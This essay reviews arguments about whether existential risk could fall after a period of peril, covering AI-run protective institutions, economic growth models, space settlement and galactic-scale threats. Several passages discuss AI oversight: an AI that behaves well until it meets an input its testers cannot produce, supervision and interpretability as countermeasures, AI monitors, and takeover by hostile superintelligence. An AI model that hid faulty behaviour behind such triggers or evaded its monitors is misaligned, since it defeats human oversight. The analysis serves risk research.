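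An institution with almost any long-term goal has a reason to prevent its own destruction, which makes a reckless one less likely to last. But this motive may not lead it to protect people. Finnveden and colleagues say pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation, because it would not run on biological hardware or need humans. An institution devoted only to its own survival could therefore outlast a disease that killed every human. To keep existential risk low, an institution must also aim for the survival of humanity, or of whatever else makes the future valuable.

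A lasting order could itself be a catastrophe, because a cruel regime that made itself permanent would destroy humanity's potential without any later disaster. Risk would then be low in later centuries only because that catastrophe had already happened.

This also limits Shulman's claim that the world will probably bounce around until it settles into some stable situation. Extinction and permanent tyranny are stable too. Suppose that each century civilisation has a 10% chance of reaching lasting safety and a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe. It will almost certainly reach one or the other within thirty centuries, but it has only a one in three chance of ending up safe. That chance depends on how likely safety is compared with catastrophe along the way, which we can't infer from the tendency to settle down.

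### Would the protector stay aligned?

*The discount rate is not zero* points out that an AI system may be aligned at first and become misaligned later, so people would need continuing protection from it. The plan to check systems against stored originals addresses this, but it detects only changes from those originals. If the founders chose a badly worded goal, or misunderstood the system they had built, every fresh copy would have the same fault, and error correction would preserve it.

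Tests can also miss faults. Finnveden and colleagues describe a system that behaves well until it receives an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise. It would pass every simulated emergency. They suggest closer supervision whenever a system receives such an input, and tools for reading its intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for these tools could eventually develop them.

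The checks work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. An institution could guarantee this by never improving its AI, or it could improve the AI in small steps and have many testers examine each stronger system. It might also have to ban any AI more advanced than its own, to avoid rivals it couldn't supervise. The case for lasting stability is therefore stronger for a worldwide institution run by roughly human-level AI than for one run by a superintelligence that no human or older system can understand. People may not be able to choose between these institutions if they build superintelligence first.

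Alignment also has to be extremely reliable. A protector with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously each century would last 100,000 years on average. That is far longer than any human institution has lasted, but much too short for Shulman's estimate of 1 in a million, which has to cover every way the protector could fail as well as every other danger. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised. Many separate governments would be harder to disable at once.

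### What protection might cost

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, and leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are unsure how much surveillance this would take. Inspectors could watch only factories if destroying the world required a large one, but they would have to monitor homes if anyone could do it in a kitchen.

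At worst, the institution could assign one AGI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone on Earth would cost several times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, watching one person would cost less than $100 a year within roughly 12 to 38 years. Chips are approaching physical limits, so the decline may slow, but money probably won't be the main obstacle for long.

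Many people would refuse to live like this. If voters can abolish the protection, it lasts only as long as they keep choosing it, but if they can't, they have lost control over an important part of their future, perhaps forever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Founders could also lock in only a narrow ban on the worst weapons and leave everything else open. Both options are more attractive than permanent rule by a fixed set of values, but each leaves some danger.

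Forethought describes a grimmer alternative to surveillance, in which rulers design their citizens' preferences so that they never want to rebel. Such a society might have almost no risk of extinction, but most people alive today would consider it a disaster.

An institution that constantly reset, copied and tested its AI workers might also harm them. If they were conscious and suffered from this treatment, the harm would be terrible. Finnveden and colleagues think people may be able to design systems for which the treatment is harmless, but they leave the question open.

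### Thorstad on the AI route

In his 2022 paper, Thorstad set aside the AI route as too large a question for one paper. In his EA Forum summary, he rejected only the arguments for a time of perils "which do not appeal to AI".

In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said critics often tell him he has ignored the one argument that succeeds, in which AI quickly becomes so intelligent that it removes all other risks. He replied that anyone who attributes such powers to AI has to explain where they come from, and that the explanation is always some version of the singularity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human level. Thorstad has written a paper against it and is including that work in a book that challenges the priority many philosophers give to the distant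 future.

His reply is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could solve every problem. It also applies to part of Shulman's case, in which aligned AI uses up the room for explosive growth before any rogue system can. But the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe needs only very large numbers of human-level AIs, reliable alignment, and enough power to stop its rivals. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis could still accept all of that.

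Slower progress could also delay the protective institution, and the longer humanity waits at high risk, the less likely it is to survive until that institution is in place.

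## Could risk fall through wisdom, economic growth or space settlement instead?

The time of perils might end without aligned AI. Humanity might become wise enough to handle dangerous technology, grow rich enough to pay for much more safety, or settle so many worlds that no single disaster could reach everyone. If none of these would lower the risk far enough, the argument that this century is pivotal depends almost entirely on AI.

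### Growing wiser

Sagan warned that a species will destroy itself if it gains power without gaining wisdom. Ord builds on this by comparing humanity to a very young person. He hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. A civilisation could become patient even if its average member did not, because institutions can have qualities that individuals lack. Bostrom describes a more modest hope, that prejudice will recede this century and people will get used to thinking about global risks, but he attributes it to "an optimist".

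Thorstad complains that nobody has explained how humanity would acquire these virtues, or how they would lower risk by so much. Taking unity as an example, suppose a country has 5% of the world's people and cares only about them. When deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, it counts only 5% of the loss. If all countries merged and cared about everyone, they would count the whole loss, twenty times as much. For China and India, each with more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad concludes that unity could make preventing extinction at most about twenty times as important to the largest countries, far less than pessimists need.

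This calculation covers only one effect of unity. A united world, like a singleton, would also have no rivals to arm against, even if people cared no more about extinction than before. But Thorstad's complaint about missing detail still applies. Countries have founded the United Nations and signed climate treaties, yet they keep separate armies and mainly serve their own people. Ord does not explain what would change this within a century or two.

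Patience has a similar problem. Reformers have proposed citizens' assemblies and commissioners to speak for future generations. Thorstad accepts that these help, but doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are. If he is right, a democracy can't become much more patient any faster than its voters do.

### Growing richer

Economic growth might lower risk even if people don't become wiser. Some economists think pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) argued that existential risk could follow the same path. Thorstad considers this "probably the best argument" for a time of perils.

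In Aschenbrenner's model, people work either on consumption goods or on safety, which includes everything from secure laboratories to arms treaties. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

risk = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total safety output, and k is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety work lowers it. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Doubling consumption then raises risk by 32%, and doubling safety output cuts it by 19%. If the whole economy doubles and the share spent on safety stays the same, risk rises by 7%.

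If β were larger than ε, growth would make the world safer even if the share spent on safety never changed. Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though people have put more effort into safety. In that case, growth raises risk unless society keeps shifting workers and scientists into safety. If ε is much larger than β, a growing population raises risk faster than safety research can lower it, even with that shift, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible". If research has low returns, ε = 0.5 and a β just under a third would be enough to produce it.

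Richer people buy more safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have better lives to lose. A later version of the model measures a person's well-being in a year as 2(1 − 1/√c), where c is their consumption and a life at c = 1 is only just worth living. People today are at about c = 9, which gives a well-being of 1.33. If their consumption quadrupled, their well-being would rise only to 1.67, and it can never exceed 2. Giving up a tenth of their consumption for safety would lower their well-being by about 2.7% today but only 1.1% after the increase.

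A poor society therefore spends little on safety, and risk rises as its economy grows. As it gets richer, it moves workers, and later scientists, into safety work. At first this only slows the rise in risk, but eventually safety grows fast enough to bring risk down. None of this requires people to care about the distant future. In the simulation, they discount future well-being by 2% a year, so they give almost no weight to anyone living a few centuries from now.

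The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ (1.5 in the example). If γ is 1 or less and ε exceeds β, risk never falls fast enough, and humanity is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Most published estimates of γ are above 1.

### When risk comes from technology

Thorstad objects that most pessimists fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as research advances, whether or not people consume more. He adds that technology can't simply replace consumption in Aschenbrenner's equation, because it contributes to safety work as well as to consumption.

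Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in a later paper, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, and believe that it now withstands this criticism. In the new model, risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Society can lower x by banning a dangerous product or paying for pandemic detection. Their simulation sets α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling A doubles the risk, and halving x cuts it to a quarter.

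Technology improves by 2% a year in the simulation. Risk starts at about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.2%. In the long run it then falls at a yearly rate of

2% × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) = 0.4%

At that rate, risk takes about 580 years to fall by a factor of ten. After the peak, it would take more than 3,500 years to fall low enough to give humanity an even chance of lasting a billion years. Because risk keeps shrinking, humanity would still have about a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

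Even so, the peak is too broad to make one century pivotal. Only about a third of the remaining risk in this simulation falls within the next hundred years. If people today removed all of that third, humanity's chance of lasting survival would rise from 65% to about 75%. The AI argument depends on a sharper peak, with nearly all the risk in one century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. Risk in the 2019 simulation kept rising for centuries, and humanity had only a 19.3% chance of surviving.

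The new model answers Thorstad's point about consumption, but it assumes that β is greater than α. Under this assumption, after any advance in technology, society can make itself safer than before by keeping consumption the same and spending the entire gain on safety. Thorstad doubts that more spending always increases safety. With today's technology, no amount of labour can stop a large asteroid, and people could misuse the technology needed to deflect one, as Sagan also feared. A ban avoids this difficulty when the danger comes from something people make, but only if everyone obeys it.

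### Who would pay for the safety?

Thorstad's other objection is more damaging. Both versions of the model assume that a single planner makes the best choices for everyone. In reality, each country would prefer others to pay for preventing extinction, since every country benefits no matter who pays. Aschenbrenner admits that countries are therefore unlikely to spend the best amount, but he suggests that institutions will aim for it over the long run.

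Suppose the world in the 2024 model consists of twenty equal countries, each responsible for a twentieth of the risk and each counting only the harm to its own people. They would start making sacrifices for safety much later than a single planner would. With the other settings unchanged, a rough calculation puts the peak about a century later, at more than 1% a year instead of just under 0.2%. Humanity's chance of survival falls from 65% to less than 5%.

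This also makes Thorstad's limit on the value of unity less discouraging than it sounds. A twentyfold increase in concern isn't enough to make humanity safe, but in this model it changes the outcome from almost certain extinction to probable survival. Reducing risk through growth therefore still requires some wisdom. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that poor coordination could prevent risk from falling as people grow richer.

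Economic growth may also fail to reduce the risk that comes from fear of rivals. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, points out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they are afraid of being conquered. Wealth doesn't remove that fear, and it pays for more weapons. Companies racing to build AI may behave in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can either raise or lower the chance of doom.

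### Would faster growth be safer?

If risk will fall once people are rich enough, they have a reason to get rich quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead in growth today would raise humanity's chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%, because it would skip a decade of danger. Stopping growth would keep the yearly risk at its current level forever, and even a small constant risk eventually leads to extinction.

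This reasoning applies to the danger of having a technology, which builds up every year that people have it. Inventing a technology can also be dangerous. Gan (2026) explains the difference for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. An AI system in use has more chances to do harm the longer it runs, so slowing down adds to that danger. Training a more powerful system adds a risk that depends on how far its abilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. If all the danger were of this kind, growing faster would not change the total, and stopping would be the safest choice.

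Both kinds of danger exist, so the answer depends on the mix of the two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of their newest version that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. But they compare speeds for technology as a whole. They accept in the 2024 paper that speeding up vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer diseases may well do more good.

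In Gan's scenario, doing safety research before developing more powerful AI could greatly reduce risk. At full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75% over an eighteen-month transition. A leading company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development schedule with a delay of up to a year. This lowers the chance to 8% if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet a strict monthly limit on risk. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the scenario is even roughly right, a year of safety research during the AI transition matters far more than ten years of general economic growth.

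### Settling other worlds

Space settlement would protect humanity by spreading people out, so that a disaster in one place would not kill everyone. If ten self-sufficient settlements each had a 10% chance of destruction in a century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. But if there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that reached every settlement, the total risk would be about 1%, and adding more settlements would not lower it. The value of dispersal therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the risk comes from disasters that can spread between settlements.

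The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than many. He cites a traditional estimate that asteroids have about a 1 in 100 million chance of wiping out humanity each year. Bunkers and food stores could help people survive such disasters, but nothing on Earth would help if a black hole or a dead star collided with the Solar System. He is right that a species must eventually leave Earth if it wants to last as long as possible. But at the rate he cites, asteroids would take about 100 million years on average to end humanity, so they give no reason to expect a large fall in risk over the next few centuries.

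Thorstad replies that pessimists mostly fear dangers that humans create. If space settlement removed all natural risk and the risk from climate change, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000, Ord's estimate of total risk this century would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Thorstad also finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence that could take control of all life on Earth would fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

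Settlements could do more against pandemics than he allows. The trip to Mars takes months, so an infection would usually become apparent on the way, and the colony could refuse to let the ship land. As one reader of a forum debate on the subject points out, a useful colony would only have to survive on its own long enough to outlast a plague or a nuclear winter and then send people back to Earth. But even if settlement removed every danger except AI, Ord's estimates would still leave a risk of 1 in 10, so the total would fall by less than half.

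Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, gives the best reply to Thorstad. Ord had written that misaligned AI would probably reach every planet if it reached one. Rendall answers that dangerous software or ideas can travel at the speed of light but need someone at the other end to receive them. Some settlers will have left Earth to get away from everyone else, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and they might cut off all contact. Distance would also make them hard to attack and give others little reason to try. He compares them to Bolivia and Bhutan, which have so little to do with each other that they don't go to war. If most settlements died but a few of these isolated ones survived, humanity would still have a long future.

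Readers of Rendall's essay objected that a hostile AI could send machines to kill the colonists even if nobody answered its messages. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down harmless people so far away, and that the colonists would probably see an attack coming. One reader replied that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth. An AI would have a reason to destroy both groups if it wanted every available resource, and otherwise it might leave both alone. If so, the colonists would be little safer on Pluto than on a remote island.

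I think the readers are right about the Solar System. Settlers there would depend on machines for air and warmth, which would make them easier to kill than people on Earth. Rendall also imagines survivors who return to a Stone Age way of life, but that is possible only on a planet where people can breathe. His argument is stronger for settlements around other stars, which attackers would need many years to reach, although some weapons might threaten even those. Thorstad expects that kind of protection to take many millennia, and humanity is very unlikely to last that long if risk stays at 20% per century.

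In a later essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall suggests there is a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, whether space settlement, a benevolent superintelligence or a development nobody has foreseen.

### The combined effect

These changes could happen together, and the 2024 growth model shows roughly how much they would lower risk. Its settings are only illustrative, but they link greater concern for survival to lower risk. The table starts from a risk of 20% per century and adds the changes one at a time.

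| Change | Risk falls by a factor of | Risk per century afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that counted a twentieth of the loss now count all of it | 11 | about 2% |
| Two centuries of 2% growth after the peak | 2.2 | about 0.9% |
| Space settlement removes every danger except AI | 1.7 | about 0.5% |
| People discount the future by 0.02% a year instead of 2% | 40 | about 0.01% |

The first three changes, all optimistic assumptions, together lower risk by a factor of about 40. Adding the hundredfold increase in patience brings the factor to more than 1,500, but people would have to care about the distant future in a way that no society ever has. Even then, the risk would be over a thousand times too high for an even chance of lasting a billion years. A fall of one or two orders of magnitude within a few centuries seems possible without AI, but the strongest claims about this century depend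 on a fall of six orders of magnitude.

Faster growth would reduce risk sooner. In the model, risk falls in the long run at a rate proportional to the growth rate, so if technology improved by 20% a year instead of 2%, risk would fall tenfold in about 58 years instead of 580. But no economy at the frontier of technology has sustained growth close to 20%, and the most plausible way to reach it is to build AI that can do most human work. In that case, growth could end the danger quickly only if humanity had already survived the AI transition.

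## Could dangerous technologies keep risk high after the transition?

If humanity builds aligned superintelligence and survives the transition, research would speed up, and some of the new inventions could be weapons. If destroying civilisation becomes easier than protecting it, risk could stay high for as long as anyone is able and willing to destroy it.

### When attack is easier than defence

A technology is offence-dominant if destroying is much cheaper or easier than defending, and defence-dominant if the reverse is true. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure this balance by dividing the defender's spending by the minimum an attacker would need to spend to expect a given degree of success. If the defender spends $3 million and an attacker needs only $1 million, the ratio is 3 and attack is easy. The ratio also depends on the attacker's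 goal, since a country that is almost impossible to conquer may still be easy to ruin.

Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. France's fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, probably in part because of cost, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

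Their models of invasions and cyberattacks show the same pattern. Growing investment first helps the attacker, who can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defender, who can close nearly all of them. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 hidden flaws, and attacker and defender search for them separately. If each finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker will have about one that the defender has not repaired. If each finds half, the attacker will have about 25. If each finds 99%, the attacker will again have about one.

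AI could push both sides along this curve quickly, because it multiplies the number of flaws they can find and drones they can build. If most dangerous technologies followed the curve, risk would rise and then fall as AI improved, which is the pattern the argument for a pivotal century depends on.

Not every technology will follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may follow it, but defence against missiles probably won't. Preventing extinction also requires a much better defence than winning most battles, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. In the software example, each side would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws before the chance of even one usable flaw fell to 1%.

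A partial shift towards defence could make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter attack, and any war is large. A strong advantage for offence makes war likely but tends to make it shorter and smaller. The model measures the states' welfare, not their risk of extinction, but a large war between heavily armed states is more dangerous for humanity than a short, small one.

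### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful. He adds that people have no way to put a ball back once they have drawn it.

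Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and the world can't reliably stop states from endangering one another. People also have very varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

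He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How disaster happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make from household materials | Policing that stops them in advance |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
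| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm | A climate several times more sensitive to emissions than the real one | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More careful study beforehand |

The last type can cause a catastrophe by accident, without malice or rivalry. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, American scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before a test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Bostrom remarks that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

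Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is well short of extinction: the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of its economic output for more than a decade. A world could suffer several such disasters and still have a long future. Existential risk would stay high only if a stronger version of the hypothesis were true, in which the black ball causes an existential catastrophe. Bostrom names this version but does not defend it.

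If that version is true, the danger may never pass. An affordable defence would remove a vulnerability, but Bostrom allows that some weapons may have no possible defence. Destruction could then keep its advantage over defence even after civilisation had invented everything it could.

### The remedies, and what they share with aligned AI

The hypothesis also shows why greater wisdom might not be enough. If one person in a million were willing to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would lower the risk from type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause disaster. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of five powers of ten, halving the number of willing people makes a difference in only about 6% of cases. In the rest, either there were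 already too few of them to cause disaster or there are still enough.

Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technology because it would be almost impossible to achieve and might be an existential catastrophe. Slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones gains time but can't solve a permanent problem. He concludes that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect against most vulnerabilities.

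To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He emphasises that both remedies could help a despotic government entrench itself. But they would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so they might have to be built before anyone knew whether they were needed.

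Shulman and others expect aligned AI to provide much the same protections, namely AI police who can stop an attack in advance and a treaty that no state can break. The vulnerable world hypothesis is compatible with the claim that aligned AI would end the time of perils, because it predicts disaster only for a world without these protections. It also strengthens the case that AI is necessary, since richer and somewhat wiser societies would remain vulnerable without enforcement of this kind.

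However, aligned AI would close the gaps only if someone used it to build the enforcing institution and that institution reached every country. If millions of people each had a system that did what they asked, those who wanted to destroy civilisation would have capable help too. Even an institution with that reach could destroy the world by accident if it overlooked a danger in an experiment it ran.

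### Threats to a whole galaxy

Settling other planets protects a civilisation only against disasters that stay local. In the EA Forum essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) looks for disasters that could destroy a civilisation of any size. One is a machine that travels between stars, builds copies of itself from whatever it finds there, and attacks any civilisation it detects.

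Another danger is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and an extreme enough event might tip a small region of it into a more stable one. That region would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. It would arrive without warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. Strange matter, also hypothetical, would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

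The table gives Stone's guesses for the five threats rated most likely to be possible.

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

Stone gives five others, including time travel and changes to the constants of physics, a 10% chance of being possible, but says 1% would be more conservative for the most speculative physics. Stone also suspects that the list contains less than half of the real threats. If the guesses are right and independent, it is more than 99% likely that at least one listed threat could end a galactic civilisation.

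### A million independent actors

Such a threat becomes more likely as civilisation grows, because each new settlement is another place where someone might cause it. Suppose a million settled planets each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending everything, and each planet's chance is independent of the others'. The chance that none of them does so in a given century is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

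The risk is therefore about 63% per century, and civilisation would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten centuries.

Ord gave this example in a comment on Stone's essay, as part of a model that also includes the benefits of settling more planets. In that model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself, and survivors on other planets can resettle it unless all the planets destroy themselves in the same century.

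| Settled planets | Risk to the whole civilisation per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% |
| 2 | about 1% |
| 6 | about 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |

Risk is lowest with six planets, and each planet after that adds more danger than protection. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the risk would also fall and then rise with many other choices. He suspects that humanity could get its total risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries without great difficulty. But with 100 billion settled star systems, keeping the total that low would require each system to hold its own chance of destroying them all below about 1 in 10 trillion per century, and he is less sure that this is possible.

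This danger would grow as people spread between the stars, so it gives no reason to expect high risk in the first centuries after the AI transition. Risk could fall after the transition, stay low for a long time, and then rise again.

A later rise in risk wouldn't necessarily make surviving this century unimportant either. If each planet has a one-in-a-million chance per century of ending everything, and there are no other dangers, humanity can expect about a million planet-centuries of life before the end. The expected total is the same whether humanity lives on a few planets for a very long time or on a million planets for a century or two. If each planet-century is worth as much as the present century, and the time of perils ends with this century, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 20,000 centuries like this one. If each planet's chance were one in a hundred,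 the same reduction would be worth only two. The importance of surviving this century therefore depends on how careful an average settlement would be, even if the whole civilisation is eventually doomed.

### What physics allows

Some of Stone's critics doubt that these disasters are physically possible. Others accept that they may be, but expect a well-governed civilisation to prevent them. Government isn't needed to prevent disasters that the laws of physics forbid, and better government can't help if those laws allow a single accident to destroy everything and nobody knows what would cause it.

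Vacuum decay is the most important case. Replying to Stone, Finnveden pointed out that the 50% figure comes from a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle. The physicists surveyed thought it much less likely that technology could ever cause it. Stone answered that arbitrarily advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can describe one, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

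Finnveden is right that being possible in principle is not enough. Suppose that defenders can beat self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligences and aliens, and that the most speculative physics deserves a probability of 1% instead of 10%. Vacuum decay is then the largest danger left in Stone's list, about three times as likely as strange matter to be a real threat. The case for inevitable doom therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay. A commenter on the essay argued that once a civilisation has spread around even one star, only a deep error in present physics could lead to its extinction.

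Uncertainty about physics also changes the calculation, because the million planets all share the same laws of nature. If there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is impossible to trigger, there is a 50% chance that this danger is zero on every planet in every century. Civilisation then has about an even chance of escaping it forever, however many planets it settles. Each century without a disaster would also be evidence that the laws of nature don't allow one. Stone accepts this reasoning but replies that a civilisation may never be able to tell zero risk from a very small one.

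Physics also limits who could escape. Under special relativity, two ships that leave home in opposite directions, each at 70% of the speed of light, move apart at about 94% of it, so light from one can still reach the other. One reader made this point to correct another, who had suggested that settlers leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all.

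Settlers could outrun slower hostile machines, at least until the settlers stopped. Vacuum decay would eventually catch them. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light and started 1,000 light years ahead, it would reach them after 100,000 years. Only the expansion of the universe could put them permanently out of reach, and the same discussion gives a rough estimate of 20 billion years for this to happen.

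### Would war in space favour the defender?

Stone (2025) expected attackers to win in the end, because for every defence there would eventually be a more powerful weapon. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by imagining a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each using the energy of an entire galaxy. He assumed that the galaxies were 2.5 million light years apart and that nobody could travel faster than light.

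An attacker could fire beams of light, which give no warning. But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit anything built around a star, because stars follow predictable paths, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that had changed course at random.

Projectiles could steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. If they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the defender could have more than 250,000 years of warning, and would only have to push each projectile slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender and would lose more than it could gain by conquest.

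*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, identifies several physics mistakes but argues that Millidge's conclusion probably still holds. Millidge underestimates how much beams spread out over such distances, which makes attack look easier than it would be. By the critique's formula, keeping an infrared beam focused on a spot 300 kilometres in radius would require an array about 100 million kilometres wide, not the thousands of kilometres Millidge suggests.

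Another objection in the critique is that deflecting a projectile would take much more energy than a nudge, about 10^20 joules for one weighing a billion kilograms. But that is about a millionth of the energy the projectile would carry at 90% of the speed of light, so the defender would still have a large advantage. A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally matched, and a civilisation with much better technology might still win.

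Distance provides most of the protection. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between neighbouring stars, and that a young civilisation on a few planets would be extremely vulnerable. Even an advanced one would be safe only if it gave up the convenience of living around stars and scattered itself among billions of moving habitats. This defence may be physically possible, but whether a civilisation would make that sacrifice in peacetime depends on how it is governed.

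Many people think that weapons in Earth orbit favour the attacker. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, considers this a misperception that leads states to arm against one another and dismiss ways of reassuring their rivals. A mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage can therefore create some of the same danger as a real advantage would.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours infers that if Millidge is right about distant galaxies, the universe will probably become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. That would remove conquest as a major source of risk, but not vacuum decay, which an attacker indifferent to its own survival might trigger on purpose. Another comment on Stone's essay points out that outsiders would also be unable to rescue the victims of a cruel society, because that society would be as hard to conquer as any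 other.

### Could the law travel with the settlers?

The 63% figure depends on a million actors who are free to make their own decisions. A commenter called Buck replied to Stone that people would probably send AI monitors along with settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden agreed, and expects interstellar settlement to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will arrive first and, if aligned, have plenty of time to find solutions.

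Monitors could keep the total risk low without being perfect. If each stopped all but one in a million of the disasters its planet would otherwise cause, and failed independently of the others, the total risk per century from a million planets would fall from 63% to about one in a million. But monitors with the same design would probably miss the same dangers. Stone notes in the follow-up essay that if every star system ran the same program, the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one. Varied designs would be less likely to fail together, but more likely to include at least one bad design.

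*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone's 2026 follow-up, is less pessimistic than the first essay. Stone now thinks that fundamental physics probably favours defence in space, and puts the chance that any threat could end a galactic civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". The new essay argues that disaster is inevitable if actors are powerful enough to cause it, free to develop different values, and very numerous. Removing any one of these three conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

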